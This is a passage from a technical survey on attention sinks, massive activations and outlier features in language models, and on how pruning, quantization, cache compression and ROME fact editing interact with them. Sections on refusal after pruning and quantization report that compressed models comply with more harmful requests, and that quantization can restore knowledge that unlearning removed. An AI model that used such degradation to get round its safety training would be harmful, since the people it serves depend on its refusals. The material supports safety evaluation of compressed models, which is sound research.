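Heads that add almost nothing because they attend mostly to a sink are obvious candidates for pruning. Sok and colleagues ranked heads by their average attention to the first token and permanently removed those with the highest scores, leaving the first and last layers intact and without retraining the models. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model must answer in writing.

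| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K, 12.5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% (12.5% removed) | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6% → 69.4% (25% removed) | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 63.1% (25% removed) | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% (12.5% removed) | 86.1% → 31.7% |

This method did better than a version of Wanda adapted to remove whole components, which left Qwen3-4B with 18.8% accuracy on GSM8K. But even with this method, Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on word problems, while its multiple-choice average barely changed.

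The way Sok and colleagues chose the heads may explain the difference. They measured attention on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at the moment the model begins its answer. A head that is idle then may be active later in a long calculation. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in LLaMA2-7B that is idle on Wikipedia articles but active on code. Zeroing it substantially worsens the model's predictions of code. Sok and colleagues also did not add back the average output of the heads they removed, so part of the damage could come from losing that constant.

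Other measures can identify idle heads better than attention to the first token does. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores for finding idle heads on 14 models, zeroing a different set of heads for each input. They measured how many heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. They could zero 4.6% of heads on average when selecting them by attention to the first token, and 12.2% when using the best alternative for each model. That alternative was usually the length of a head's output vector relative to those of other heads in the same layer.

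Output length works better because it reflects both attention and value vectors. A head can place 90% of its attention on a sink and still output a large vector from the other tokens. Another can spread its attention over several tokens with short value vectors and add almost nothing.

The 12.2% figure is slightly inflated because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the best of 11 alternatives for each model after seeing the results. It also doesn't mean an editor can permanently delete 12% of the heads, because different heads are idle on different inputs.

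Schallon (2026) argues in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* that sink heads can be repairable rather than redundant. The argument is based on BLOOM models in which 31% to 44% of heads attend almost entirely to the first token.

### Diffusion language models

The models described so far write one token after another. A diffusion language model instead revises a whole text over many steps, and each token can attend to those before and after it. Myrzakhan and colleagues found that during generation, the sinks stayed near the beginning of the text in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 but moved in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, typically from earlier to later positions. Sink positions varied by orders of magnitude more in the diffusion models.

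Diffusion models also seem to depend less on any particular sink. Myrzakhan and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Rulli and others, in which masking the strongest sinks during generation reduced performance only slightly. They suggest that these models have other ways to combine information from different tokens. Since the sinks move, another token might also become a sink in place of the masked one.

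Their own method does not delete sinks. It reduces the influence of sink tokens on the scores that decide which weights to prune. If $\phi_j$ measures how strongly token $j$ acts as a sink, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over steps, they replace that token's activations $X_j$ with

$$\tilde X_j = (1-\phi_j)\,X_j$$

before computing the score of Wanda or SparseGPT. The table shows LLaDA's average accuracy on eight tests, which was 57.93% before pruning.

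| Weights removed | Wanda | Wanda, sinks reduced | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, sinks reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57.43% | 57.62% | 57.23% | 57.68% |
| 50% | 52.70% | 53.18% | 52.34% | 52.36% |
| 75% | 29.99% | 30.94% | 32.57% | 32.57% |

The gains are below one point, and some could be due to chance. They suggest that the pruning score can largely ignore sink tokens in LLaDA, but the masking experiments are more direct evidence that the model can work without particular sinks.

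### Refusal after pruning

Ordinary pruning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examines small language models after whole layers are removed. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning, depending on the model family, and 29% to 51% afterwards.

Retraining can restore refusal, but the result depends on the training text. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining that included safety examples brought back this pattern. A method that used no safety examples produced a model that refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but also only 50% of unsafe ones.

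A pruned model may also comply with harmful requests less often only because it has stopped making sense. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore separates refusals from incoherent answers. With Wanda, safety behavior changed sharply as the share of weights removed rose from 30% to 50%. At 50%, the models complied with fewer harmful requests, mainly because more of their answers were incoherent. Counting every failure to comply as safe would make this damage look like an improvement.

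The same study looked for components responsible for refusal. At 50% sparsity, pruning 30 components that had seemed critical to safety left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after pruning random ones. Refusal in these models therefore does not seem to depend on a few irreplaceable parts, unlike text generation in Llama-7B.

These refusal measurements do not show that the change in refusal is linked to attention sinks, massive activations or outlier features. Removing layers could weaken a massive activation, but losing one completely often also ruins a model's general abilities. Sok and colleagues removed sink heads but did not measure refusal. A direct test would be to restore the massive activations in a pruned model to their average values before pruning and check whether refusal returns.

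## Quantization and cache compression

Quantization can fail because a few very large values, called outliers, make the rounding too coarse for all the others. Methods that work well at 8 or 4 bits keep these outliers but store them more precisely, spread them over many dimensions or confine them to a few fixed tokens. Methods that shorten the cache, where a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, must preserve the attention sinks. Quantization can also change which harmful requests a model refuses, and it can bring back knowledge that developers had trained the model to forget. The returning knowledge can be explained without outliers, but their part in the changes to refusal is still unclear.

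### One large value sets the scale

With the 8-bit formula given earlier, each step in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state that Sun and colleagues (2024) measured is 2,622/127, or about 20.6, so every value with a magnitude below about 10.3 rounds to zero. A 4-bit version has only seven steps on each side of zero, each about 375 wide.

| Value in the hidden state | Original | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
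|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 | 2,622 | 2,622 |
| 4th largest | 477.3 | 475 | 375 |
| 5th largest | 156.9 | 165 | 0 |
| 10th largest | 45.7 | 41 | 0 |
| 100th largest | 10.6 | 21 | 0 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

At 8 bits about 100 values survive, and at 4 bits only the four massive activations do.

Giving each token its own scale limits this damage to the spike tokens, whose ordinary entries matter little to the model, but it does not help with outlier features, which are large at almost every token. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of choosing scales for the 8-bit activations of OPT-66B. The model's average accuracy on four tests was 69.5% before quantization. It fell to 33.1% with one scale for everything and to 32.9% with one per token, but only to 69.4% with one per dimension.

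Using a separate scale for each dimension does not suit fast integer hardware. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over dimensions, $\sum_j x_j w_j$. A token's scale is the same for every term, so the hardware can add up the integers first and apply the scale once at the end. If the scale changed with $j$, the hardware would have to apply it to each term before adding.

Practical systems also rarely quantize the residual stream. SmoothQuant uses 8-bit numbers for the inputs to matrix multiplications and keeps normalization in 16 bits. Most of these inputs have already been normalized. In LLaMA2-7B, normalization reduces the massive activation in dimension 2533 to about 1.26, so even a shared scale no longer has to cover values in the thousands. The first token's other entries, which average 0.0048, would still mostly round to zero.

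Massive activations originate in the last step of a feed-forward block, whose input is not normalized. In *PrefixQuant*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found input values above 1,500 at this step in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B. When they rounded activations to 4 bits with a separate scale for each token, two of 2,048 tokens accounted for 94.7% of the squared error in the layer's output.

But squared error is a poor measure of the harm because large values dominate it. In the 8-bit example above, the original values have more than 100 times the power of the rounding error, a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, even though nearly all of them became zero. The same problem affects a test of eight recent models by Chen, Tian and colleagues, who rounded the layer with the largest activations to 8 bits using one scale. Most models with medium or large peaks scored 10 to 14 decibels, while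 Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose largest value is only 122, scored 29.1. Clipping the largest 0.1% of values before rounding reduced most scores to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels, because it removed the spikes that held most of the power. But clipping also leaves finer steps for the ordinary values, so we can't tell from these scores which version predicts text better.

### Keeping outliers in 16 bits

Dettmers and colleagues directly measured the effect on predictions in models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The table shows perplexity for the three largest models.

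| Number format | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, a scale for each token and each output | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

They place the start of the failure at 6.7 billion weights. Between 6 and 6.7 billion, outlier features spread from 65% of layers to all of them, and from 35% of token positions to 75%. The damage is still moderate at 6.7 billion, but at 13 billion the quantized model predicts worse than a quantized model half its size. Using a single scale also raised the smallest model's perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76, so size was not the only factor even in these experiments. Ahmadian and colleagues later trained a model with 52 billion weights that lost almost nothing at 8 bits, so the threshold does not apply to all models.

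LLM.int8() splits each matrix multiplication in two. If $O$ is the set of dimensions that contain a value above 6.0, the output is

$$Y \approx \underbrace{\sum_{j\in O} X_j W_j}_{\text{16-bit}} \;+\; S\underbrace{\sum_{j\notin O} X_j^{\text{int8}}\, W_j^{\text{int8}}}_{\text{8-bit}},$$

where $S$ converts the integer result back to the original scale. Models with up to 13 billion weights had at most seven dimensions in $O$, so the 16-bit part needed only about 0.1% more memory. The method preserved accuracy in models with up to 175 billion weights. Its disadvantage is speed. It can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion weights, and Xiao, Lin and colleagues note that the split is hard to run efficiently.

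### Moving the scale into the weights

SmoothQuant avoids the split by dividing each activation dimension by a number $s_j$ and multiplying the matching weights by the same number:

$$\sum_j x_j w_j = \sum_j \frac{x_j}{s_j}\,(s_j w_j), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

Before rounding, the output is exactly the same. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the quantization difficulty moves from the activations to the weights, and a value of 0.5 worked well for most models.

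Suppose an outlier dimension has activations of up to 64, an ordinary one has activations of up to 1, and both have weights of up to 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the outlier dimension gets $s = 16$, so its activations and weights both now reach 4. The ordinary dimension gets $s = 2$, and both reach 0.5. The ratio between the two dimensions falls from 64 to 8 for activations and rises from 1 to 8 for weights, and eight bits can handle both.

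Xiao, Lin and colleagues report negligible loss at 8 bits in models with up to 530 billion weights. The method calculates $s_j$ once, on sample text, and the division can usually be built into the preceding normalization step. But *DFRot* (2024) points out that scaling only transfers outliers to the weights and works poorly when they are very large. Scaling is also poorly suited to massive activations, because a value of $s_j$ large enough for a spike token would shrink the same dimension at every ordinary token, leaving very few quantization steps to represent it.

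### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation can spread a large value over all dimensions. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, use the fact that rotating a vector does not change its length. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix and the learned gains have been absorbed into the weights, then

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

QuaRot replaces every matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream with $WQ^\top$, and every matrix $V$ that writes to it with $QV$. The changes cancel out because $Q^\top Q = I$, so the model computes the same function as before.

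For $Q$, the researchers use a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. With 4,096 dimensions, that magnitude is 1/64. After the rotation, a spike token with entries of 2,600 and 1,500 has a magnitude of about 64 or 17 in every dimension. This rotation adds no computation when the model runs because it is merged into the weights beforehand. Values inside the blocks need further rotations, some of which the model must compute as it runs.

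With 4-bit weights, activations and cache, LLaMA2-70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of tests. At 6 and 8 bits there was no loss. SpinQuant, a later method, trains the rotation instead of choosing it at random.

Rotation cannot shrink spike tokens to the size of ordinary ones because it preserves the length of every vector, which is also part of why it leaves the model's function unchanged. After rotation, a spike token's vector still has a length of about 3,000, compared with about 13 for an ordinary token. Chen, Liu and colleagues found the same problem inside the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA2-7B. Rotation reduced the largest token's peak from 4,161 times the median token's peak, but still left it at 461 times.

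A rotated model depends on its massive activations as much as the original did. The rotation spreads each one across all dimensions, so an editor who searches for single large entries could overlook them.

### Storing the spikes in a fixed prefix

PrefixQuant makes spikes form in a few fixed tokens before the text begins. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a little sample text and count the tokens whose largest value exceeds 64 times the median token's largest value.
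2. Choose the most frequent of these tokens as a prefix. For LLaMA2-7B, the prefix is a full stop, a newline and the beginning-of-sequence token. Llama-3-8B needs only the last of these.
3. Run the prefix through the unquantized model once and store its keys and values.
4. Put the stored keys and values in front of every text that the quantized model processes.

The prefix for LLaMA2-7B contains both kinds of token that normally become spike tokens, so later tokens don't become spikes. Because the spike tokens' keys and values hardly depend on the text, the model can reuse stored copies. Unlike a rotation, a prefix changes the model's input, so the outputs may not exactly match the original model's even without rounding.

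Chen, Liu and colleagues quantized the weights, activations and cache of Llama-3-8B to 4 bits, adding the parts of their method one at a time. Plain rounding gave a perplexity of 1,282. Rotation lowered it to 24.98, then better-chosen scales to 11.70, the prefix to 7.53 and fine-tuning to 7.23. The prefix helped even more when the scales were fixed in advance, lowering perplexity from 141 to 7.93. Spikes do the most harm in that setting because all tokens share a scale.

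The next table compares complete methods at 4 bits on the same model.

| Llama-3-8B | WikiText perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.14 | 62.07% |
| QuaRot | 8.41 | 34.25% |
| SpinQuant | 7.36 | 51.93% |
| PrefixQuant | 7.26 | 56.00% |

MMLU is the fairer comparison because SpinQuant trained its rotation on WikiText. Even PrefixQuant loses six points on MMLU, though only 1.6 with 8-bit activations. QuaRot's good result for LLaMA2-70B did not hold for Llama-3-70B, where perplexity rose from 2.85 to 6.82.

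The measured damage from quantization can depend heavily on the choice of test. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, QuaRot scored 71.68% on five reasoning tests, close to the original 72.71%, but only 38.37% on MMLU. Either the reasoning tests missed a severe loss or something went wrong in the MMLU run.

Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that models trained with gates that reduce outliers lose about 1.2 points at 4 bits, but the study used different models and tests.

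### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. To save memory, a system can keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested this with LLaMA2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with newlines, so the content of these tokens hardly mattered.

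The collapse happens because softmax forces attention weights to sum to one. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. If that token leaves the cache, the remaining weights become five times larger, and so does the head's output. If the head gave that token 99%, the output becomes a hundred times larger. Heads that added almost nothing to the residual stream then add large vectors to it.

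Models differ in how badly they fail. The table shows perplexity on a longer test of 400,000 tokens, with a total cache of 4,096 tokens for LLaMA2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| First tokens kept | LLaMA2-7B | MPT-7B | Falcon-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,360 | 460 | 17.90 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 11.95 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.12 | 12.02 |

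The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the distances between them never exceed those used in training. It ran stably on texts of four million tokens, up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window for each new token. It does not extend the model's memory, because it discards everything between the first four tokens and the window.

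Xiao, Tian and colleagues also trained small models with a dedicated sink, a learned token at the start of every training text. Keeping only that initial token in the cache gave a perplexity of 18.01, while a standard model needed at least two initial tokens to reach 18.05. With no initial tokens kept, perplexity rose to 1,235 in the model with the dedicated sink and to 27.87 in the standard one. The dedicated sink made the dependence easier to locate but much stronger.

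### Protecting sinks in a quantized cache

Many cache compression methods now preserve sink tokens, as Su and colleagues note in their survey. If the system rounds the cache instead of shortening it, sinks can make the rounding less accurate because their keys and values are unusually small. Suppose ordinary keys lie between 4 and 6 in some dimension. A sink key of 0 that shares their scale widens the range from 2 units to 6, so each rounding step becomes three times as large.

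*KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) measured how attention sinks affect the error from quantizing the key-value cache in LLaMA2-7B. When the quantization scales were fixed in advance from sample text, excluding the sinks reduced the squared error by up to 81% for keys and 68% for values. When each token had its own scale, computed as the model ran, the sinks did not affect other tokens. Rounding also distorts a sink's own value vector, which changes the nearly constant contribution the sink makes to every later token.

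A common precaution is to keep the keys and values of the first few tokens in 16 bits, but some sinks occur later in the text. KVSink finds them through their massive activations. For each model, Su and Yuan identify in advance the layer where these activations emerge and one dimension that holds them. When the model reads a prompt, KVSink picks the tokens, usually five, with the largest activations in that layer and dimension, and leaves their keys and values unrounded. KVSink does not need the attention weights, which fast attention software does not make available.

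In LLaMA2-70B with a 4-bit cache and fixed scales, keeping the first five tokens at full precision left perplexity at 59.5. Keeping the five tokens selected by KVSink instead brought perplexity to within 2.5 points of the unquantized model's. Su and Yuan call the remaining gap marginal, but it is large for a model whose perplexity is normally between 3 and 4.

The KVSink paper also adds KVSink to KVQuant, a more elaborate method that already protects the first token. The table shows WikiText perplexity with a cache of about 2 bits per number.

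| Model | 16-bit | KVQuant | KVQuant with KVSink |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.12 | 7.46 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.57 | 16.26 | 5.10 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.75 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.75 | 9.75 | 8.83 |

The large gain for LLaMA2-13B is surprising, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at that model's first token. Chen, Liu and colleagues used a lower threshold and also found outlier tokens such as "the" and the full stop. Tokens with activations too small to make them spike tokens may therefore still need protection at 2 bits. The gains shrink when KVQuant also keeps the most extreme 1% of numbers in 16 bits, with LLaMA2-13B improving only from 4.80 to 4.71.

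### Refusal after quantization

Perplexity and accuracy do not show whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused. The numbers in brackets show how many requests the model refused before quantization but complied with afterwards.

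| Model | 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% (13.3%) | 32.8% (56.6%) | 16.6% (86.7%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% (0.4%) | 71.6% (2.6%) | 13.4% (91.8%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% (5.3%) | 76.6% (12.0%) | 34.7% (72.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% (20.2%) | 32.2% (24.6%) | 18.4% (82.5%) |

The overall refusal rate can hide many changes in which prompts a model refuses. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B refused only seven fewer prompts than the original model, but it complied with 22 that the original had refused and refused 15 that the original had answered. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused more prompts at 3 bits than it did originally, but still complied with 25 that it had refused before. Anyone checking a quantized model should therefore compare its answers with the original model's, prompt by prompt. The 2-bit results need more caution because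 incoherent answers can distort these counts, as they can after heavy pruning.

Good accuracy does not guarantee stable refusal either, a point also made by the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on multiple-choice questions better than the other models at 4 bits, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. The choice of model mattered more than the number of bits, since refusal rates before quantization ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models. According to a short review in *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually makes models less safe, but it can also strengthen refusal, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

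Some quantization methods also fine-tune the model, so the training text matters too. *Q-resafe* (2025) compares harmful output before and after quantization, including when the fine-tuning data pair harmful requests with harmful answers, and proposes a safety patch for quantized models. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to repair models that fine-tuning has made less safe. Its average harmful score was 7.64%, about five points lower than the best alternative. Quantization therefore need not weaken safety if the procedure takes safety into account.

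Outliers could explain part of the change in refusal, since a damaged sink alters the output of many heads at once. The HarmBench results weakly support this. Gemma-2-9B, whose answers barely changed at 4 and 3 bits, also tolerated the deletion of its massive activations in the tests by Owen and colleagues. Mistral-7B, whose answers changed far more often, collapsed in those tests. But two models are too few to establish a link, and they differ in many other ways.

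A direct test would quantize the same chat model to the same number of bits with and without protection for its sinks, then compare refusals. Su and Yuan made such a comparison only for perplexity. The test would also need a control for ordinary rounding noise, because any small disturbance might flip a borderline refusal. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares quantization with matched random changes for this purpose. If equally small random changes also disrupted the refusals that protecting the sinks restored, the sinks would probably not be a special cause.

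### Unlearned knowledge can return

Unlearning trains a finished model to forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books, while preserving its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the methods designed to preserve other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. In one Harry Potter case, the share rose from 13% to about 89%.

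Their explanation is that unlearning changes the weights too little. To avoid harming other abilities, these methods use very low learning rates, typically 0.00001 or less. Quantization to $N$ bits then rounds each weight to a multiple of

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where the maximum covers a group of weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.1. A weight that unlearning moved from 0.230 to 0.235 becomes 0.2 either way, so rounding erases the change. The 8-bit step is 0.00625, and the two weights round to different values. When rounding erases most of the changes, the quantized model is nearly the same as a quantized copy of the original, which still has the knowledge.

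As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues raise the learning rate only for the parts of the model that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. This reduces how much of that knowledge the model recovers, but the results depend heavily on the exact settings.

This explanation does not involve activation outliers, so the same thing would happen in a model without attention sinks or massive activations, as long as the changes to its weights were smaller than the rounding steps. Protecting the sinks would therefore probably not keep the removed knowledge from returning. An unusually large weight could make the problem worse by widening the rounding step for its whole group. The same risk applies to any edit that makes small changes to many weights, including safety training, so an editor needs to test the quantized version that people will use.

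## Editing facts in the weights

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a widely used method for changing a single fact, alters one weight matrix. For a small share of facts, this ruins the whole model. The cause is an inconsistency in ROME's code that does serious damage only when the subject of the fact has an abnormal internal vector, as the first token does. Other edits leave the model working but seem to make later layers attend too strongly to the edited subject, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

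### A feed-forward matrix as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one internal vector at a time. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token.

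ROME therefore edits the output matrix of one such block, called $W_{\text{down}}$ earlier and $W$ here. It treats the matrix as a store. The values of the block's neurons at a token are the key $k$, and the output $Wk$ is the value that the block retrieves. (These keys and values have nothing to do with those in attention.) To install a new fact, ROME needs a matrix $\hat W$ that returns a new value $v_*$ for the subject's key $k_*$ and changes the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text and $C = KK^\top$, the best solution in terms of squared error is

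$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The numerator is a column multiplied by a row, so the change has rank one. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $\hat Wk_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the subject's key. It equals 1 for the subject itself and should be close to 0 for unrelated tokens.

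Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ once, from Wikipedia text. To get a key that works in many contexts, they put each of 50 random texts, 2 to 10 tokens long, in front of the subject and average the resulting keys. They then search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

### One edit can ruin a model

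Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to make single edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, starting from the original model each time. The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. Most edits were harmless, but a few raised perplexity into the thousands. The 30 worst models did markedly worse on three standard tests, and when the researchers asked one of them to write text, it produced only nonsense.

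The usual checks on an edit can miss this damage. In GPT-2-XL, Yang and colleagues changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275, and accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense was 54.6%, close to guessing. But the edit got a perfect score for locality, which measures whether unrelated facts survive. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero for locality, although perplexity was only 68 and accuracy on the same test was 70.8%.

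Two groups then found the cause independently. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, noticed that ROME's code does not follow its published formula. It mixes the averaged key $\bar k$, computed with random text before the subject, with the key $k^u$ from the prompt alone:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk^u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^u}.$$

For most subjects the two keys are similar, and mixing them does little harm. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, compared edits that ruin a model with ordinary ones and found that the denominator is close to zero in the harmful cases. The table also shows what happened when they used $\bar k$ throughout.

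| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, harmful edits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Highest perplexity after a harmful edit | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| The same with $\bar k$ throughout | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |

An appendix to the same paper reports even higher maxima for the harmful edits, such as 179,186 for GPT-2-XL, but the model is useless at either value.

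A small denominator magnifies the edit's effect on unrelated tokens. If an unrelated token's overlap $\bar k^\top C^{-1}k$ is 0.1, its output changes by about 1% of the intended edit when the denominator is 9.60, but by 250% when it is 0.04. The edited prompt still gets exactly the right value, because its key is $k^u$, which makes the overlap equal to the denominator. The edit can therefore succeed on its own prompt while corrupting the block's output almost everywhere else.

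### Why the first token triggers the collapse

In nearly all the harmful cases in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. This makes $k^u$ the key of a first token, while the random text used for $\bar k$ moves the subject to a later position. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of these prompts, the subjects' keys looked normal. The first tokens of harmless prompts had the same abnormal keys, so the abnormality was there before the edit.

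First-token keys also hardly differ from one another. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2-XL, their average distance from their center is 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. Yang and colleagues did not determine why, but one would expect this of spike tokens, because normalization makes their vectors nearly identical.

LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid this collapse because they put a beginning-of-sequence token before the text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, all three collapsed on the same facts. In GPT-2-XL, giving the subject the second position's embedding reduced average perplexity after the harmful edits from 19,878 to 1,398, but the same change did not help in GPT-J or LLaMA2-7B. That fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 relies on its position vectors to mark the first token, while Llama models do not.

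*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, July 2026) reproduced the collapse in GPT-2-XL with a fact from outside the earlier samples. The edit placed China in Antarctica, using a prompt that begins with "China". Perplexity rose 50-fold, and both the denominator and the size of the update were off by three orders of magnitude. Two control edits did no such harm, one with a multi-token subject at the start of the prompt ("Sri Lanka") and the other with a single-token subject in the middle ("The capital of Germany is"). In this small sample of three edits, neither a single-token subject nor a subject at the start of the prompt was enough by itself to cause the collapse.

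### Preventing the collapse does not install the fact

Using $\bar k$ throughout, as in the published formula, keeps the model intact. Yang and colleagues call this version C-ROME, and Gupta and colleagues call theirs r-ROME. But C-ROME succeeded on only 5.19% of the edits that had ruined GPT-2-XL, apparently 4 out of 77. For ordinary facts, the success rate is usually above 90%.

C-ROME fails when a prompt starts with the subject because it stores the new value under $\bar k$, but the prompt looks it up with $k^u$. The block then delivers only the fraction $\bar k^\top C^{-1}k^u / \bar k^\top C^{-1}\bar k$ of the needed change. If we take 0.04 for the numerator and the ordinary 9.60 for the denominator, that fraction is about 0.4%.

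As a second repair, Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompt when using the edited model, so that the subject was no longer the first token. The table gives success rates on the previously harmful facts.

| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-ROME, prompt alone | 5.19% | 30.59% | 18.65% |
| C-ROME, random text before the prompt | 100% | 100% | 91.27% |
| The same, with the prompt reworded | 16.88% | 32.94% | 29.37% |

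The prefix makes the edit work for the original wording, but success on reworded prompts stays well below the method's 42% to 50% for ordinary facts. The test was also favorable, because the random text came from the same set that the researchers had used to compute $\bar k$. Adding the prefix doesn't change the model, so anyone who leaves it out and types a question that begins with the subject will usually get the old behavior.

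Average scores hide this gap because the affected facts are rare. Across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues found that the model preferred the new answer to the old one 99.92% of the time with the original code and 99.74% with r-ROME. Benz and colleagues confirmed that r-ROME brings perplexity, the denominator and the update size back to normal after the edit about China, but these measurements don't show whether the model now places China in Antarctica.

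Gupta and colleagues also tried using $k^u$ throughout, which makes the lookup match the prompt. But all first tokens in GPT-2-XL have nearly the same key. When the subject comes first, the formula therefore implies that an edit stored under the key for "China" would also change the block's output for any other word that begins a text. Their averages would not reveal this side effect.

The repair matters most when an editor changes many facts one after another, since a single harmful edit ruins all that follow. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer for 62.4% of the facts with the original code and for 97.9% with r-ROME. Damage still built up with r-ROME, as the score for similar but unedited facts was 80.6% when it made each edit in a fresh model and 59.5% after the whole series. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) points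 to one possible reason. After 10,000 edits, the edited layers produced a much larger share of the model's total activation length than neighboring layers did. Such large outputs could drown out other layers' contributions when the model normalizes the residual stream, much as a spike does.

### Full stops in LLaMA2-7B

LLaMA2-7B collapses on a different set of facts when its beginning-of-sequence token is in place. CounterFact has only 21 such facts, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Yang and colleagues considered these cases too rare to pursue and left them unexplained.

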